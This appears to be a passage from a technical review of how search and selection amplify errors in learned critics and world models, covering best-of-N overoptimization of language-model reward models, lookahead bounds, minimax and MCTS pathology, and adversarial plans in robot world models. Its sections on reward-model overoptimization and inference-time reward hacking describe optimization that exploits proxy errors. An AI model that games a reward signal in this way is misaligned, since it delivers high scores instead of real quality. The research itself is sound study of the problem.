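If the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, the turning point n* is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5 and about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25. The formula is only a first approximation, but it shows how sensitive n* is to the spread of scores among wrong answers. A test with 100 samples would reveal the harm for the critic with σ_w = 1.5, but would probably show only improvement for the one with σ_w = 1.25.

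### Shrinking high estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values chosen before seeing any estimates, and a model of how accurate the estimates are, then combines them to get each option's expected true value. In the normal case with a prior mean of 0, this means multiplying the score by T/(T + S). The winning score of 3.55 among 100 options shrinks to 1.77, which is right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that an analyst who chooses by these corrected estimates will get no surprise on average.

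Shrinking the scores corrects the forecast, but it can change which option is chosen only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose T = 1, one option scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their corrected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second is the better choice. To make this comparison, a planner needs an estimate of each score's reliability, but an ordinary critic outputs only the score.

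The correction also depends on the prior. If the designers believe T is 4 when it is really 1, they will multiply the 3.55 by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.84, which is still more than one unit too high. If they set T too low, they will dismiss options that are excellent. Gelman and two colleagues, working independently of Smith and Winkler, published a related solution in 2007 that used hierarchical Bayes, a method that estimates the prior from the data. This helps if the options resemble one another, but it helps less with kinds of options that are rare in the data.

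Getting the shape of the errors wrong is worse, because shrinkage can only remove the errors that its model describes. In the heavy-tailed example, an option that scores 3 has a 77% chance of being good, and one that scores 100 has a 51% chance. An agent that knew the true error distribution would prefer the option that scores 3. An agent that assumed normal errors would shrink both scores by the same factor and still choose the one that scores 100. The rare flaw causes the same problem. Halving every score turns 6 into 3, which is still well above 1.77, the halved score of a typical winner among 100 ordinary options.

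### Early measurements of falling quality

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues observed the rise and fall in a language-model system at OpenAI (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, trained a model to write solutions, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model, the *verifier*, was an outcome reward model that made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it was effectively a value function. At test time, the system used the verifier for best-of-N.

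With a verifier of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the share of problems solved rose up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger samples contained more solutions that fooled the verifier. Their explanation fits the results, but the curve alone doesn't establish what was wrong with those solutions. The researchers mostly used 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit.

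Gao and colleagues studied the effect in much more detail. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human preferences and called its output the *gold* score. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they sampled several answers, picked the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score. As the number of samples grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

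For best-of-n, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions at up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For large n, d grows roughly as m(n) does, so the αd term behaves much like the normal-error calculation, where selection is partly for noise but keeps improving the choice. The −βd² term produces the decline. Gao and colleagues argued that independent normal noise could not explain this decline, and attributed it mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

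The gold model was also a network, so the experiment shows what happens when one reward model imitates another. It leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, so it could understate the problem, although the proxies' errors may also differ from those of models trained on human judgements.

Later work has revised the explanation for the decline and made it look less universal. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors were thin-tailed too. They concluded that the decline in Gao and colleagues' results probably occurred because the errors and true values weren't independent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula similar to the one Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning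 also described training methods with no separate reward model. The decline can therefore occur in systems without an explicit critic.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four patterns as n increases: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They use the turning point to choose n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The best gold score a proxy could reach grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about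 40%. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking among normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the calculation above.

Gui and colleagues looked for the decline using answers whose correctness a program could check. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per problem, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, they found no statistically supported decline when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. When one reward model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four answers per problem and was six percentage points lower at 256. These pools were far smaller than Gao and colleagues' 60,000 answers, and accuracy that rises up to 256 answers could still fall with more.

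## When looking further ahead corrects value errors and when it makes decisions worse

In the experiments just described, searching more meant comparing a larger number of complete answers. An agent that acts step by step can also search more by looking further ahead before it uses the critic. In the corridor example, an agent that looks one step ahead enters the side passage, but looking three steps ahead is enough to find the reward at the goal.

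### How much lookahead can repair

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) bounds how much an agent can lose by trusting its critic. The error e is the largest gap at any state between the critic's estimate, V-hat, and V*, the value under the best possible policy. This is a stricter standard than comparing V-hat with the value under the agent's own policy. If an agent stands still half the time, a critic that was exactly right about that agent would value A at 0.61, but V* there is 0.81, so e would be at least 0.20.

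Suppose the learned model is perfect, and the agent finds the H-step plan with the highest score, carries it out in full and then plans again. Its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

2γᴴe / (1 − γᴴ)

The proof compares the chosen plan with the best one. A plan's score is its real rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's score for the final state, so it differs from the plan's true worth by at most γᴴe. In the worst case, the critic's error raises the chosen plan's score by γᴴe and lowers the best plan's score by the same amount, so the chosen plan is worth 2γᴴe less than the best one. The agent can lose this much again on each later plan, but each plan starts H steps after the previous one, so its loss is discounted by another factor of γᴴ. The total is 2γᴴe(1 + γᴴ + γ²ᴴ + …), which equals the formula above.

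At γ = 0.99, the limit is 198e for one step of lookahead, 19e for ten and 3e for fifty. The limit falls partly because real rewards replace some of the critic's estimate. If every step earns the same reward, the first fifty steps supply 39% of the return, and the critic estimates only the rest. But going from one step to ten lowers the critic's weight only from 0.99 to 0.90, so the most that a single plan can lose falls only from 1.98e to 1.81e. The limit drops from 198e to 19e mainly because the agent relies on the critic once every ten steps instead of at every step.

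Most planners of this kind, including MuZero and TD-MPC2, choose again after every action. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) states the same limit for such an agent, but its proof treats the path the agent follows as if it were the plan the agent chose. A simple case shows why this fails. Suppose the agent can wait, for a reward of −c, or set off along a path where every reward is 0, so that all the true values are 0. The critic gives +e to the state H − 1 steps along the path and −e to every other state. Setting off at once scores −γᴴe, because the plan ends one step past the state valued at +e. Waiting one step and then setting off ends at that state and scores −c + γᴴe. If c is less than 2γᴴe, the agent waits, and because it gets the same scores each time it plans again, it waits forever. With γ = 0.99, e = 1, H = 10 and c = 1.8, it loses a discounted total of 180, while an agent that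 stuck to its first plan would lose 1.8.

Two other results together give a limit that does hold for replanning. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) showed that planning H steps and taking the first is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better critic, which is the original critic after H − 1 Bellman updates that each use the best action. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) points out that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The better critic is wrong by at most γᴴ⁻¹e, so the one-step limit becomes 2γᴴe/(1 − γ). The waiting example can be made to come arbitrarily close to this limit. Efroni and colleagues warn that not all one-step results still hold when γ is replaced by γᴴ.

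| Steps of lookahead | Weight of the critic's score | Largest loss if the agent completes each plan | Largest loss if it replans after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 198e | 198e |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19e | 181e |
| 50 | 0.61 | 3.1e | 121e |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.3e | 27e |

The comparison understates the benefit of replanning because it assumes a perfect model. A real robot slips, and its model is imperfect, so it gains a lot by checking where it has ended up.

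For one simple class of systems, enough lookahead can make up for a very poor estimate of future cost. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a controller that minimizes a cost and estimates the future cost from state x as Kx². With one step of lookahead, the controller is stable only for certain values of K. But for any K of zero or more, however far from the best value, there is a depth beyond which the controller is stable.

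All of this depends on the search reaching rewards. In a corridor of fifty squares, a three-step search from the start would reach no reward and would again compare only the critic's scores. When γ = 1, as in board games and most work on language models, the critic's weight doesn't shrink with depth, and neither formula gives a finite limit. Looking further ahead then replaces the critic's estimate only where the search reaches the end of the game or the problem.

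### Errors in the learned model

A learned model brings errors of its own, which accumulate along the plan. Let m be the largest difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the same set of next states. (This is the *total variation distance*.) After t steps, the model's forecast can be off by as much as tm. Sikchi and colleagues add this to the limit for an agent that completes its plans:

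2/(1 − γᴴ) · [C + p/2 + γᴴe]

C = m · [R · (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴ · H · V_max]

R is the largest possible reward, V_max is the largest score the critic can give, and p is how far the planner's plan falls short of the best one under the model. C grows with depth while γᴴe shrinks. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the critic's errors matter more than the model's, which they expect when training data are scarce.

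For example, suppose γ = 0.99, m = 0.0001, e = 0.01, rewards and scores are at most 1, and the planner always finds the best plan. The limit is then 2.0 for one step, 0.28 for fifteen and 0.49 for fifty, and the best depth is about fifteen. This result depends on capping scores at 1. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, returns can reach 100. With V_max = 100, the growth of C exactly cancels the division by 1 − γᴴ, so the model's errors contribute 2γmR/(1 − γ)² at every depth, and the limit keeps falling as the agent looks further ahead.

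The growing number of possible action sequences is another practical reason to stop early. With ten actions per step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. A planner that can try only a few hundred sequences will probably miss the best ones as H grows, which increases p.

Sikchi and colleagues tested lookahead on simulated robots, using critics trained by two existing methods on fixed datasets. Adding the planner at test time raised performance by an average of 16% over one method and 29% over the other. The gains varied widely. On medium-quality data, the second method's score rose from 32 to 56 for a hopping robot but only from 39.3 to 39.5 for a running one. The planner also stayed close to the trained policy and penalized plans on which several learned models disagreed, so we can't attribute the gains to looking further ahead alone.

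The critic matters as much as the lookahead in these systems. Leaving it out amounts to scoring every final state as 0, which makes e as large as the highest true value. In separate experiments where the robots learned as they acted, Sikchi and colleagues found that a planner with the same horizon and no critic did poorly. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* reports a similar result for a planner with an accurate simulator. Over a short horizon, a simulated humanoid lying on the floor stood up when the planner used a learned critic, but without one it quickly sat up and didn't find the sequence of movements for standing. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) also found that planning can compensate for an inaccurate critic, and used planning with a learned critic on an industrial robot arm that had to reach around obstacles.

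### What a worst-case limit leaves out

A large error at a single state makes e large. In the corridor, the critic is wrong by at most 0.03 at A, B and C, but by 0.95 at D, so e is 0.95. With γ = 0.9 and three steps of lookahead, the formula bounds the loss at 5.1. An agent starting at A could lose at most 0.81, and with three steps of lookahead it loses nothing.

The limits become even looser when theorists measure the critic's error against the value of a policy that is still learning. Lin and colleagues did this when they adapted Sikchi and colleagues' theorem to TD-MPC2, whose critic greatly overestimated values on some tasks. They replaced V* with the value of the policy prior, which multiplies the critic's term by (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)², or about 19,800 at γ = 0.99. They call a related limit of theirs "quite loose".

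The actual loss can also rise with search depth even when the limit on it falls. A tree with ten actions per state has 10 leaves after one step and 1,000 after three, so a deeper search is much more likely to reach a rare state that the critic badly overrates. The search may then choose worse actions, unless the rewards along the way outweigh the error. The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes the worst-case error at every depth.

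### Lookahead pathology in minimax

Game theorists found in the 1980s that deeper search can make decisions worse, and called this *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces the discovery to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl on minimax search. They studied artificial board-splitting games, in which each final position is a win or a loss independently of the others.

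A small game shows how this happens. Each player has two moves at every turn, every position is a win for one side, and the winning player always has exactly one winning move. An evaluation function labels each position as won or lost for the player to move, and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent is winning, so a one-move search labels the position as won if the evaluation is wrong about either of them, which has a probability of 19%. In a won position, the search labels the position as lost only if the evaluation is wrong about the winning move and right about the losing one, which has a probability of 9%.

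The average error rate has therefore risen from 10% to 14% after one step of backup, and it keeps rising. If the program breaks ties at random, it finds the winning move from a winning position 90% of the time when it looks one move ahead, 83% at three moves, 73% at five and 64% at seven.

Nguyen and Ramanujan credit Nau and colleagues with a unified explanation of pathology, published in 2010, based on three properties of a game and its evaluation. The first is the *branching factor*, the number of moves at each turn. A higher branching factor makes pathology worse. With ten moves in the example instead of two, a lost position would look won 65% of the time after one step. The second is *local similarity*, the degree to which nearby positions have similar values, which protects against pathology. If both moves from a won position kept the win, the position would look lost only if the evaluation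 were wrong about both, which has a probability of 1%. The third is *granularity*, the number of different values the evaluation can give. A coarse evaluation gives many moves the same score, so the program has to guess between them.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) compared two evaluation functions in a game-playing program. The program played worse as it searched deeper when the function recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels. This fits the case for lookahead above, since recognizing a win replaces an estimate with a real outcome.

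### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search avoids the same problem, since it averages results instead of taking their maximum and minimum. They tested UCT, the most widely used version, which has no policy prior. Its exploration bonus for a move is c√(log n / n_move), where n is the number of visits to the position and n_move is the number of visits to the state after the move.

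They needed very deep games whose true values they knew without searching, so they invented *critical win-loss games*, which a program can build from the top down as the search reaches each position. Every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, every move by a winning player keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one move does, as in the two-move game above.

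Their theorem says that at a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of N positions will show lookahead pathology if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This holds even if the evaluation is perfect. A constant this large makes the exploration bonus outweigh everything else, so the search spreads its visits evenly and Q becomes an average over the tree. In the two-move game, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. Two moves later, 50% of the positions below the right move are won, compared with 25% of those below the wrong move. Four moves later the figures are 37.5% and 31.25%, and ten moves later they differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so the average becomes less useful for choosing a move as the tree deepens.

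The evaluation here has no errors, so the fault lies in the averaging. Minimax with the same evaluation would find the winning move at any depth. Averaging limits the harm from one overrated leaf, as in the earlier comparison of backup rules, but weighting all replies equally amounts to assuming that players move at random.

The theorem alone has little bearing on practical programs, because it requires a constant of about 330 for 100 positions and 233,000 for 10,000, while the evaluations range only from 0 to 1. With an ordinary constant, UCT gives more and more of its visits to the better moves, and earlier theory shows that it eventually finds the best move.

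The experiments used much smaller constants and imperfect evaluations. Nguyen and Ramanujan took about 100,000 chess positions from games of random moves and another 100,000 from games of strong play, all ten moves into the game (counting each player's moves separately). They recorded the chess program Stockfish's evaluation of each position without search, and used a deep Stockfish search to decide which side was winning. This gave them one distribution of evaluations for won positions and another for lost ones. Whenever UCT reached a position in an artificial game, it received an evaluation drawn at random from the matching distribution.

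For each setting, they generated 500 games with a maximum depth of 50 and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. They then divided UCT's accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at 10, so a result below 1 means extra search made its choice of move worse. At a critical rate of 1, extra search did harm with every exploration constant, number of moves per position and type of evaluation they tried. At 0.9, the harm was clearest when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. At a rate of 1, it persisted in games up to 2,000 moves deep and with evaluations taken from Othello.

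Minimax also got worse with depth in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The evaluations were fine-grained, so pathology doesn't require coarse ones. On the artificial games from the 1980s, however, UCT showed almost no pathology, though the researchers could test only small versions of those games.

### Why chess mostly escapes

*Research Re* (2024) cites several studies in which deeper search in chess went with better play, and deeper search on faster hardware was one of the main reasons for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Yet the critical rates of real chess positions seem to suggest that deeper search should make play much worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated these rates using about 20,000 positions for each combination of depth and style of play, and 40–50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9.

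Some of the high rates may come from the method. It ignores draws, so a level position counts as a win for whichever side Stockfish scores slightly higher, and a tiny change in that score can turn a "win" into a "loss". The rates also vary within a chess game, whereas an artificial game keeps the same rate throughout. By 36 moves in, most chess positions had a rate below 0.1 or above 0.9. A chess search will often pass through stretches where most moves preserve the result.

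In the artificial games, UCT's evaluation errors were also independent from one position to the next, while a chess program that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the next in a similar way. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging, but they also make it less likely that one move looks better than another by chance. *Research Re* says that deeper minimax doesn't work well unless the true values of a position and its successors are strongly correlated.

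Finally, a chess search can find checkmates, which AlphaZero scores exactly. MuZero's search lacks this protection, but MuZero still plays strongly, so the lack probably does little harm in ordinary positions. Nau and colleagues did find pathology, where deeper search makes decisions worse, in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search suffers from it in any real application, and recommend that users plot performance against search effort before relying on more search.

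### Spacing out the critic's judgements

Researchers have also reported pathology in path-finding, where there is no opponent. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) tested a way to make this kind of search less sensitive to errors. Their program generates and scores *subgoals*, which are states several actions ahead, instead of scoring the state after every action.

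They first tried the idea on an artificial grid with six dimensions and a side length of ten, where the route from one corner to the opposite one takes more than 50 steps. The critic's score was minus the true distance to the goal, plus independent normal noise. The program always expanded the state with the highest score so far, and could visit 500 states. Each expansion produced one state as close to the goal as possible and several random ones, all within k steps. These are the success rates for k = 1, which is ordinary search, and k = 4:

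| Standard deviation of the noise | One step at a time | Subgoals up to four steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.3% |

Moving one step closer to the goal improves the true value by 1, and moving four steps closer improves it by 4, while the noise stays the same. At a noise level of 10, a state one step closer outscores the current state 53% of the time, and a state four steps closer does so 61% of the time. When it moves four steps at a time, the program also needs only about a quarter as many good choices to reach the goal. An agent that completes its ten-step plans benefits in the same way, because it relies on the critic less often.

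The experiment tests the spacing between evaluations more than search depth, and it makes the task easier by guaranteeing a good subgoal at every expansion. A learned generator is less reliable. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, just over 65% of generated subgoals were closer to the solution, 17% were further away, and another 5% made the puzzle unsolvable.

Czechowski and colleagues also measured the errors of real learned critics. On solutions to a set of inequality proofs, the critic's score fell between one state and the next 32% of the time, but only 2% between states four steps apart. In Sokoban, they compared groups of nearby states that were all equally far from the solution. The critic's scores within a group had a standard deviation of 2.43, while one step toward the solution raised the score by only 1.34 on average. In 64% of cases, some state in the group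 outscored the best state one step closer to the solution, compared with 29% for the best state four steps closer. Subgoal search solved more of the puzzles than ordinary search with the same budget. On the largest boards, subgoal search solved 77% and ordinary search 58% when each could visit 5,000 states. When each could visit only 50, they solved 46% and 2%.

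## Plans that lead into states the critic and the model do not know

The learned critics for Sokoban and inequality proofs made sizeable errors even on ordinary states. Errors are usually larger in an *off-distribution state*, a state unlike those in the training data. The side passage D was an example. Training moves a network's output towards the right answer only for the examples in the data, and its output elsewhere depends on how it generalises from them. A learned model has a similar weakness with actions, because its data include the consequences only of actions that the agent has tried.

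An agent that repeats its old behaviour mostly stays in states where its networks are accurate, because that behaviour produced their training data. A search also considers other plans, some of which lead to unfamiliar states. For example, suppose a planner compares 100 familiar plans, each with a true value of 0.5, and 10 unfamiliar plans, each with a true value of 0. The scores have independent normal errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the familiar plans and 0.5 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest familiar score averages 0.63 and the highest unfamiliar score averages 0.77, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan about two times in three. With ten times as many plans of each kind, it picks one almost every time.

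As in the corridor, the error behind a high score may lie either in the critic or in the learned model's forecast.

### MuZero's model and unlikely actions

He and colleagues studied errors in the learned model. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander, in a version without randomness) and 20 to play Breakout. They measured error as the gap between predicted and real rewards over a sequence of actions, so the measure doesn't involve the critic.

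When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the models were nearly exact over a few steps, but their errors grew steadily over longer sequences. The longest sequences were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths that MuZero was trained to predict. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

He and colleagues next ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, in all three tasks and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' choices became less random.

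Many unlikely sequences are bad, and misjudging them does little harm unless the model overrates them. So the researchers also tested each saved model on the policies the same agent had followed at other points in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later policies. Those policies were often better, and a search can't reliably find a better policy if its model misjudges it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

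He and colleagues then tested planning itself. They replaced the value network at the leaves with random play inside the model, so the critic's errors could not affect the result. They compared this search with one that used the real environment instead of the learned model, and ran both with and without the policy prior.

Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than search with the real environment. With the prior and enough simulations, it beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the real environment did. It never beat the prior in Breakout. The complete MuZero agents did gain from planning in Breakout, so the critic probably supplied much of that gain. But random play is a crude way to judge a Breakout position, so the test may understate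 what the model contributes.

The policy prior seems to keep the search away from the model's larger errors as well as speed it up. After 2,000 training steps in Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller along the paths searched with the prior than along those searched without it. The prior acts as a penalty on departing from the agent's usual actions, which keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well but also limits how much planning can improve on them. In three tasks without randomness, He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their sign, so their results show where the model is unreliable but not how often the search selects its overestimates.

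### How MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model

MuZero plays Go at a superhuman level despite these errors. To find out why, Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They added a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the board or screen.

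The decoder's pictures were mostly accurate for positions like those the agents had played recently, but worse for positions from the agents' earliest games, which the trained agents no longer reached. For these, the decoder drew blurry stones in the wrong places on the boards and left out the ball in Pong. In one Gomoku search tree, states that followed an illegal move, or a move made after the game was over, also came out blurred. The critic's scores, however, stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, which helps explain why MuZero can manage without the exact rules in its tree.

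Guei and colleagues then compared the critic's scores for the model's predicted states with its scores for the real states that the same moves produced. In Go, the error in a single score grew with the number of predicted steps. An average of 15 or 30 successive scores had a much smaller error, probably because some scores were too high and others too low. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction, but they stayed within a narrow range.

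These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Guei and colleagues treated the critic's score for the real state as correct, so they measured only the errors the model adds. They also followed moves from games the agents had played, and He and colleagues found that the model is most accurate for the moves an agent tends to choose. Guei and colleagues left Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man out of the averaging test because the models for those games had learned less well. In these two games, the agents played worse once a search reached thousands of simulations per move. In Go and Gomoku they kept improving as searches grew, and in Pong they scored equally well at every search size.

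### Adversarial plans in latent world models

Some robot planners use a learned model but no critic, which makes the model's errors easier to study. A *latent world model* predicts how a robot's actions will change the features that a visual network extracts from a camera image. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner searches for actions that minimize the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal image, rather than maximizing a learned value. When a plan with a very small predicted distance fails, the cause is usually an error in the model's prediction.

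*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares this kind of planning to making an adversarial example, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an optimizer has adjusted until an image classifier labels it a cat. The paper calls a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when the agent carries it out.

Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). Like TD-MPC2, it repeatedly samples action sequences and moves its sampling distribution towards the best ones. In this case, each round sampled 300 sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After 30 rounds, the planner returned the mean of the latest distribution as its plan. The researchers ran each round's plan in a simulator to see when a longer search stopped helping.

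On the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. When CEM planned with a world model called DINO-WM, its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, but the real cost began to rise after the 11th.

Tian and colleagues compare planners by their *adversarial rate*. Among the problems that a planner's plan solves after at least one round, this is the percentage that its final plan fails. They also test MPPI, a related planner that weights candidate sequences by their cost.

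| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 47% | – |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (navigation) | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM, PushT (pushing a block) | 8% | – |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze (navigation) | 0% | – |

A plan that succeeds by luck in one of the 30 rounds also counts as solving the problem, so luck may explain some of the smallest rates, but it is much less likely to explain rates around 50%.

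Another measurement on Wall shows the selection for errors directly. Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and real costs. In round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their real costs. By round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. This percentage plays the same role as T/(T + S) in the normal model of the optimizer's curse. It may fall because the surviving candidates differ less in real quality, or because the search has moved to plans that the model predicts less accurately.

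Checking whether predicted states looked unfamiliar did not catch adversarial plans, because those states looked normal. In all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and in 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The predicted cost, the distance from the training data and several other novelty measures were little better than chance at separating adversarial plans from successful ones. These plans resemble the case in which the model wrongly predicts that the side passage leads to C, where even an accurate critic does not help.

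The individual actions don't always look unusual either. Limiting every action to the range found in the training data reduced CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside that range, the rate stayed at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

On Wall, the researchers traced most of the problem to faulty data. In the images, one unit of action moved the agent two units, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model's accuracy on test data looked normal, but it predicted only half of the agent's true change in position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and the final plan solved 82% of the problems. So a search can exploit mistakes in the training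 data as well as gaps in it.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. They train a small second network to look at two successive states and work out which actions led from one to the other. During planning, this network reads the actions back from the states that the model has predicted. If the model predicts a short movement where the plan contains a large action, the actions that the network reads back will not match the planned ones. The planner then minimizes

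predicted cost + λ · mismatch

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5, while a plan that really works has a cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, so the planner prefers the plan that works. The check doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan. It only has to penalize the adversarial plan by more than the model's mistaken preference for it.

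The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different groups of five lead to the same state. For example, moving left and then up usually ends in the same place as moving up and then left. The second network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted the sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover each action did no better than predicting the average.

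With the check, CEM's final plan solved 76% of the problems on Wall instead of 39%, and 79% on Cube instead of 64%. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 56% to 94% on Wall. Planning took at most 3.1% longer in the two cases that Tian and colleagues timed. The gain on Reacher was small, from 37% to 41%. They note that the sum of the actions fits that task less well because the arm responds to its motors in a more complicated way.

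These figures are for agents that carry out a whole plan without observing the environment again. An agent that replans can recover from a bad plan, so it needs the check less. On Wall, replanning solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. In that setup, each search also stopped after ten rounds, before its plans started to get worse. On Cube, adding the check to replanning still raised the success rate from 70% to 81%.

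The check did not significantly improve planners whose adversarial rate was already 8% or less, and it made some of them worse. JEPA-WM's success rate on PushT fell from 67% to 52%, and DINO-WM's on PointMaze fell from 100% to 92%. Designers therefore need to know the adversarial rate before they add the check. Measuring it requires running many plans from the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a physical robot.

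### Retraining the model on the planner's own plans

If missing data were the only problem, the obvious remedy would be to run the planner, record where its plans actually lead, and train the model on the results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their cost is again a distance to a goal image. Their planner calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions to lower it, instead of sampling plans.

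On PointMaze, the predicted cost fell during planning while the real cost did not. CEM showed almost no gap between the two, and Agrawal and colleagues suggested that sampling is more robust to model error. But Tian and colleagues found that CEM with the same world model had an adversarial rate of 0% on PointMaze and 52% on Wall. PointMaze seems to be an easy case for CEM, so its robustness there may not carry over to other tasks.

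Retraining on the planner's own plans raised the gradient-based planner's success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%, but the gap between predicted and real cost did not shrink. On PushT and Wall, success did not change at all. A second method worked much better. Agrawal and colleagues took the existing training examples, changed the states and actions slightly in whichever direction most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the original next state anyway. The gap on PointMaze shrank, and success rose on all three tasks:

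| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's plans | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

They conclude that missing data doesn't necessarily cause the gap. Training on altered examples made the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions changed, so the planner had fewer false low points to settle in. The altered examples were close to the original ones, so a model may have exploitable errors very near its training data as well as far from it.

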